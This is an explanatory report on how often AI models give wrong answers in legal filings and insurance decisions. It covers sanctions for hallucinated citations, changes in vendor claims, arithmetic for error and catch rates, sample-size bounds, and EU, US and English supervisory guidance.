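In a 2026 survey by EPIC Law Firm Group, seven of 13 insurers that cover lawyers for professional mistakes reported an increase in AI-related claims over the previous year. Eileen Garczynski, a principal at EPIC, told Snape that underwriters in earlier surveys had worried about AI but hadn't seen any claims.

This is good evidence that such claims now exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. An insurer that went from one claim to two counts the same as one that went from ten to 100. Insurers also hear about a mistake only if the client discovers it and blames the lawyer, and someone then has to connect it with AI. Underwriters now ask law firms about AI, so they may recognise a connection they would have missed a few years ago.

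In the court records, Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These figures include both fines and awards of legal fees, but not the time judges and opponents spent looking for cases that didn't exist.

### How vendors changed their claims

Some lawyers told courts that they had trusted the companies selling the tools. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin used archived web pages to compare those companies' past and present marketing.

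In spring 2024, LexisNexis published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It later replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph that repeated the claim. In the original post, LexisNexis promised only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that the answers would be perfect. The promise didn't cover links to real cases that don't support the sentence citing them, an error that is harder to notice than an invented case. One lawyer quoted the claim in court to explain a faulty filing and still received a $3,500 fine.

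Casetext said its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which bought the company in 2023, later wrote of reducing hallucinations and urged users to check everything. vLex replaced a section on "safeguarding against hallucination" with the advice to "trust but verify". Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey had ever promised error-free output.

He had expected to find that vendors generally promised perfection and then retreated. He concluded that the main vendors had been more cautious than he thought, though most still overclaimed. He examined only written web pages, and he suspects that sales staff and trainers promised more. The changes show only what companies were willing to advertise. Finding out whether the products improved requires testing them, as Magesh and colleagues did in 2024.

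### Errors that leave little trace

*A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) analyzed more than 400 legal incidents up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common type, with misrepresented precedents also frequent. Tests of models with web search can show the opposite order. For example, on HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with search cited real sources that didn't support its claims far more often than missing or wrong ones. The tools and subjects differ, but the contrast is probably partly because fabricated citations are easier to detect. A law clerk can find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it.

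The Princeton team planted errors in excerpts from the older briefs and had a GPT-5 agent look for them. The agent reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, and it caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented rulings and 53% of wrong page numbers. But the overall scores that Liu and colleagues report imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct, so a person would have to check each flag before a court could act on it. A case missing from a free database isn't necessarily fake either, since CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations in the original briefs.

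A lawyer who learns of an error may fix only the visible part. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left in the false account of the cases, which were real (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

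Some errors leave even less evidence. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, warns of arguments that "quietly hurt the client". If a model overlooks the best precedent, the result looks like a weak brief. Graders in Saturn's test of financial questions found many omissions because they had a list of what each answer needed, but a judge has no such list. A court can't see interpretive drift either, because it sees only the filed version.

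An insurance claims desk has fewer safeguards against model errors than a courtroom, where an opponent has a reason to check every citation. If a model overlooks an exclusion in a warehouse policy and the insurer pays, the owner is unlikely to complain. If it reads "storm" too narrowly and the insurer refuses the claim, the owner may accept the decision, and a challenge would look like any other dispute over cover. To count these errors, an insurer would have to recheck a random sample of its AI-assisted files, including undisputed ones.

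## What measured error rates mean for insurance and other regulated decisions

How many errors such a recheck finds depends on how often the model is wrong and how often staff notice. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers ask a model 10,000 coverage questions in a year, and it answers 400 of them (4%) wrongly. If the handlers catch 70% of those errors, the other 120 influence decisions.

errors that influence decisions = questions × error rate × (1 − share caught)

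Not all 120 errors lead to a wrong decision, because a handler may have other grounds for the right one. But a more accurate model may not reduce the number of missed errors. By the same formula, if the error rate fell to 2% and the handlers, trusting the model more, caught only 40% of its errors, they would still miss 120.

### Errors that nobody challenges

An average catch rate may not show which errors get through. Suppose half of the 400 wrong answers are "covered" and half are "not covered", and the insurer requires a second signature on payments but not on refusals. The handlers might then catch 90% of the wrong "covered" answers and 50% of the wrong "not covered" answers.

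| Wrong answer | Number | Caught | Influence decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Covered" | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| "Not covered" | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 280 | 120 |

The overall catch rate is still 70%, but 100 of the remaining 120 errors go against the customer. If one in ten of those 100 customers complains, the insurer learns of ten wrongful refusals, and the other 90 look like correct decisions.

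Some errors never reach the insurer. McGuireWoods, a US law firm that represents policyholders, describes businesses that ask a chatbot whether their insurance covers a loss, are told "no coverage" and never file a claim. The insurer has no file to recheck, so even a random sample of its decisions would miss the error. In the warehouse example, the owner might accept a narrow reading of "storm" without learning that courts generally interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

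McGuireWoods gives no count of such cases, and it sells the legal advice it recommends to these businesses. It also argues that models tend to answer "no coverage" because their training text emphasises general rules over exceptions and because they hedge when the law is unsettled. This is plausible, but the firm cites no test of it, and models can tend the other way, as the smallest Llama 3 model did in the study by Purushothama and colleagues. An insurer should therefore measure how often a model wrongly denies coverage separately from how often it wrongly finds it.

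Underwriting errors can be just as hard to notice. If a model wrongly reports that a warehouse has no sprinklers, the underwriter quotes too high a price and the owner buys a policy elsewhere. If it wrongly reports that the warehouse has sprinklers, the price is too low, and nobody has a reason to check for them until there is a fire.

In capital reporting, one misreading can affect the whole company. In the earlier reinsurance example, if the contract allows 72 hours per event but the language model reads 168, the insurer expects $10 million that it won't receive. If an actuary then enters the wrong figure in the insurer's capital model, the error recurs in every simulated storm that lasts more than three days. Even if there is a 70% chance of catching this error, there is still a 30% chance that the whole calculation is wrong.

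### Weighing errors by the harm they do

In a count of 120 errors, a wrong telephone number in a letter counts the same as a wrongful refusal. Suppose two systems answer the same 10,000 questions and handlers catch 70% of every kind of error. Each minor error they miss costs $100 to correct, and each major one costs someone $50,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 200 |
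| Minor errors that get through | 114 | 45 |
| Major errors that get through | 6 | 15 |
| Cost of minor errors | $11,400 | $4,500 |
| Cost of major errors | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Total cost | $311,400 | $754,500 |

System B makes half as many errors but does about 2.4 times as much harm. It lets through nine more major errors and 69 fewer minor ones, so it does more harm at any prices where one major error costs more than about eight minor ones.

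The ranking depends more on who decides which errors are major. When Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of clinical reviewers to judge severity, the two reviewers in each pair agreed barely more often than they would by chance. If a second panel reclassified nine of B's 15 major errors as minor, A would become the more harmful system.

An insurer rating the severity of errors also has to decide whose losses to count. A wrongful refusal to pay appears in its accounts as money saved, so a scale based only on the insurer's costs would count the worst errors for customers as gains.

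### How many clean answers show a low error rate

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If a model is wrong on a share p of questions, the chance that it answers n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

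| Questions answered without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even a perfect score on a test of 200 questions, roughly the size of the reinsurance benchmark, cannot establish an error rate below about 1.5%. A single error raises that bound to about 2.4%.

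Measuring major errors requires larger tests because they are rarer. Before review, System B makes 50 major errors in 10,000 answers, a rate of 0.5%. A test of 200 questions would find no major errors 37% of the time. To show that major errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of answers, the insurer would need 3,000 answers without one. Grading them would cost about $150,000 at the roughly $50 per answer assumed earlier.

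The formula is also valid only if the questions are independent and the grader catches every error. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of a question about each of 20 clauses, and the model interprets each clause the same way every time. The test then has 20 independent trials instead of 200, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. A grader that catches only 85% of errors raises the bound for 200 independent questions from 1.5% to about 1.8%.

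### Why a vendor's average may not apply

The bound only covers questions like the ones in the test, so a vendor's result may not apply to an insurer with different documents. Suppose a vendor's system is wrong on 1% of questions about standard policy forms and 11% of questions about policies that brokers negotiated clause by clause. If 90% of the vendor's test questions concern standard forms, its average error rate is

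0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

An insurer that specialises in large commercial risks might have the opposite mix, with only 30% standard forms. Its error rate would be

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%

The vendor's figure is correct, but the insurer would get four times as many errors as it expected. A larger vendor test would not help unless its mix of questions also changed.

Dsouza and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the company's more surprising rules in their underwriting test. Old scanned policies, a different search system or a newer model version could also change the error rate. An insurer should sample its own questions at random, add extra questions from the rare categories where errors would cost most, and then weight the results to match its actual mix of questions.

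### How often people catch wrong answers

The opening example assumes that 70% of errors are caught, and getting that figure wrong matters as much as getting the error rate wrong. Public records can't supply the true figure because they rarely include errors that someone corrected in time.

Analysis Group (2026), an economic consulting firm, summarises a review of research on how consumers respond to hallucinated answers from chatbots. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey published the review in *Current Opinion in Psychology*. They argue that researchers often conflate skepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision).

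To stop a wrong answer, a claims handler has to doubt it, check it and then reject it. If handlers doubt 90% of wrong answers, check 85% of the ones they doubt, and reject 92% of the ones they check, they stop only about 70% of wrong answers. An insurer that surveyed its handlers and found that they doubted 90% of wrong answers might greatly overestimate how well its review works.

Findings about consumers may not apply to professionals. A claims handler can open the policy and knows how to read it, but may also have 40 files to finish that day. The students in Fan and colleagues' study took about an hour to check each answer, and a five-minute review can't be as thorough. At the students' pace, checking 10,000 answers would take about six people a full year.

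An insurer can measure how often its handlers catch wrong answers by planting some in their ordinary work and removing any they miss before a customer is affected. If handlers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. At those rates, between 84 and 156 of the 400 wrong answers in the opening example would get through. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a handler who notices an invented endorsement may still not notice that clause 11 is missing.

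The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, expanded its guidance, *Effective supervision*, in June 2026 to address AI. Under the guidance, a supervisor may check only a small sample of standardised, low-risk work, but the sample should include work that the junior did not ask the supervisor to check. For high-risk work, the supervisor might need to know something about every file.

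The SRA illustrates the danger with a fictional firm whose paralegals use a template to advise clients on leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template. The supervising partner looks at current work only when a paralegal asks about something difficult, so the error goes unnoticed for more than five years. The story doesn't involve AI, but a model that consistently misreads one clause could cause the same problem, because its answers would look routine and handlers would have no reason to refer them to a supervisor.

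### What supervisors require in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, according to the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. The category doesn't include property insurance or claims handling, so a model that reads the warehouse policy falls outside it.

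The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for life and health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

EIOPA (2025) wrote its Opinion to explain to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither high-risk nor prohibited. It stresses that the Opinion sets no new requirements. Insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do, considering how many customers it affects, how far it acts on its own and how it affects the company's finances. A system that could seriously affect customers or the insurer's solvency needs testing before release and continually afterwards.

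Each insurer sets its own level of accuracy and chooses measures that suit the system. EIOPA mentions accuracy and recall, which is the share of relevant cases that a system finds. An annex of optional examples includes a record of how the insurer measures performance and what level it considers satisfactory. The record would be much more useful if it also included how an error is defined, where the test questions came from and what share of errors staff catch.

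EIOPA accepts that nobody can fully explain how some systems that process text reach their output. If no suitable alternative exists, an insurer can compensate with stronger safeguards and more human oversight. It then matters a great deal how many errors that oversight catches, but EIOPA asks only for training to make it effective, not for a measurement of how well it works. EIOPA also considers existing complaints procedures normally sufficient for customers whom an AI system has harmed, although they do little for a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal.

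An insurer remains responsible for a system it buys from a vendor. EIOPA expects insurers to obtain information about a system's limitations and the data used to test it. If a vendor withholds details to protect its intellectual property, the insurer can rely on contract terms, outside audits or its own testing. Testing is the best of these for estimating errors, because a contract can provide compensation but doesn't help the insurer find errors that have gone unnoticed.

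### What supervisors require in the United States

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American states coordinate insurance regulation, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Carrier Management (2023) reported that the bulletin is meant to ensure that decisions made or supported by AI are accurate and comply with laws on unfair trade practices. It also lists documents that a state may request during an examination. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* notes that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation.

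The NAIC has since developed a set of questions for examiners, which it calls the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of changes to the draft, it adds to existing examination handbooks. An earlier draft, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, has four parts:

- how much the insurer uses AI
- how it governs that use
- details of its high-risk systems
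- details of the data behind its models

A pilot began in March, with states using the questions in examinations of insurers' conduct and finances (NAIC, 2026). Twelve states took part, according to Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026). The NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its fall national meeting, after two rounds of public comment. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators want to see how insurers validate their systems, monitor performance and record changes.

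Monitaur, which sells software for managing AI, also describes a presentation that the rating agency AM Best gave at an NAIC meeting in August 2026. The AM Best speaker distinguished written policies from evidence that they work, such as cases in which a person challenged, changed or stopped an AI output. Such cases show that some review takes place, but their number is hard to interpret. If handlers override 1% of answers, the model may be excellent or the handlers may not be paying attention. Planting known errors and counting how many the handlers catch would help distinguish between these explanations.

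In comments on an early NAIC draft, the American Council of Life Insurers argued that the questions suited a study of AI's effects on consumers better than a review of a company's finances. It proposed a separate tool for financial examinations. The distinction is reasonable, since wrongly refused claims and misread reinsurance contracts require different tests. But a financial examination that ignored wrongly refused claims could miss a large amount owed in compensation.

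Some states are adding their own rules. California will require insurers to assess how AI and other risks could affect their finances (*California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Connecticut has proposed continuing tests of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). Insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

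US regulators' current guidance on how banks should manage model risk does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Three federal agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which had been the main guidance since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains that the agencies left these technologies out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it does cover, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until they issue something more specific, American Banker argues, bankers must work out many of the risks for themselves.

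### What the solicitors' regulator requires

In its June guidance, the SRA asks firms to ensure that people review AI-assisted work with appropriate scrutiny and professional judgement. An authorised individual, such as a solicitor, remains ultimately responsible for the work.

The SRA then issued a warning notice in August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), telling solicitors to satisfy themselves that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. These checks go further than confirming that the case exists, and they would catch many of the misdescribed cases that graders found in commercial legal tools. They would not reveal a better case that the model overlooked.

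The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets the standard of work but lets firms decide how to meet it. The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports without knowing how many AI-assisted documents solicitors produced.

### Do existing model-risk rules fit language models?

None of these European, American or English texts sets a maximum error rate. There are good reasons not to set one limit for every use. A limit strict enough for refusing insurance claims would be needlessly expensive to meet for a system that drafts internal meeting notes, and a firm could meet almost any limit by defining errors leniently. But without a limit, a firm can choose its own standard and pass it with an easy test. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how well the older rules for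 mathematical models work for language models.

Insurers already have to list their important models, have independent staff validate them, monitor their results and control changes. EIOPA allows them to extend these procedures to AI. AAE (2025), the association of European actuaries, adds that actuaries have long managed risk and work under professional standards backed by disciplinary bodies. Using the existing procedures avoids creating a separate AI department with no authority over the decisions it reviews.

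In *Prudential Reliability of Large Language Models in Reinsurance*, Dong makes the fullest case for this approach, arguing that any AI system with a material effect on underwriting, pricing or capital should face controls equivalent to those for an insurer's capital model. One control, retrieving the source of an answer, resembles checking where a list of claims came from before accepting it. Another, human review, resembles the work of an underwriting committee. Insurers would also keep each prompt, the retrieved passages and the output, so that a supervisor could reconstruct an answer.

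Keeping the output is essential because a supervisor who repeats the question may get a different answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found such changes even at the setting meant to prevent them. Dong acknowledges that variable output and uncertain data sources can conflict with supervisors' expectations, but concludes that existing rules can accommodate reliable AI if responsibilities are clear, data are traceable and others can verify the checks. She relied partly on SR 11-7, which US agencies replaced five months later with guidance that excludes generative AI. The American guidance was for banks, and her argument from European insurance law is unaffected, but the change shows that regulators don't all share her view.

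The new US guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which is an awkward fit for an answer about clause 3, because that answer is an interpretation. An insurer can compare a model's predicted storm losses with the losses that occur. But if nobody challenges a wrongful refusal, no later event reveals the right answer, so someone has to read the policy again to find the error.

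Record-keeping is also difficult for an insurer that buys access to a commercial language model. For high-impact systems, the examples in EIOPA's annex include keeping the training data and the random starting values (seeds) that help others reproduce a model, and such an insurer usually has neither. The annex allows other ways to make a system auditable, and saving the model's answers to a fixed set of policy questions could be one.

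Approval is also harder to define. AM Best's speaker cited research showing that more computing power can improve an AI system's performance even when the underlying model stays the same. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions varied widely with how much it reasoned. An insurer that approved the model by name could later run it at a cheaper setting with a much higher error rate, so the approval should also cover the settings, instructions and search system.

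Existing rules make clear that the insurer is responsible for the system and must keep testing it, so new legislation would add little on responsibility. The rules give much less guidance on how to count wrong interpretations, so an insurer has to work that out itself.

It could start from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose an insurer decides that no more than ten major errors in 10,000 answers should influence decisions. In the test with planted errors, handlers caught 70 out of 100, but the true catch rate could be as low as 61%. At that rate, 39% of errors get through, so the model's major-error rate must be no higher than

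10 / (10,000 × 0.39) = 0.26%

By the 3/n rule, the insurer would need to test about 1,170 independent answers from its own work and find no major errors. It would also have to repeat the test after any change to the model or its settings that could affect the answers.
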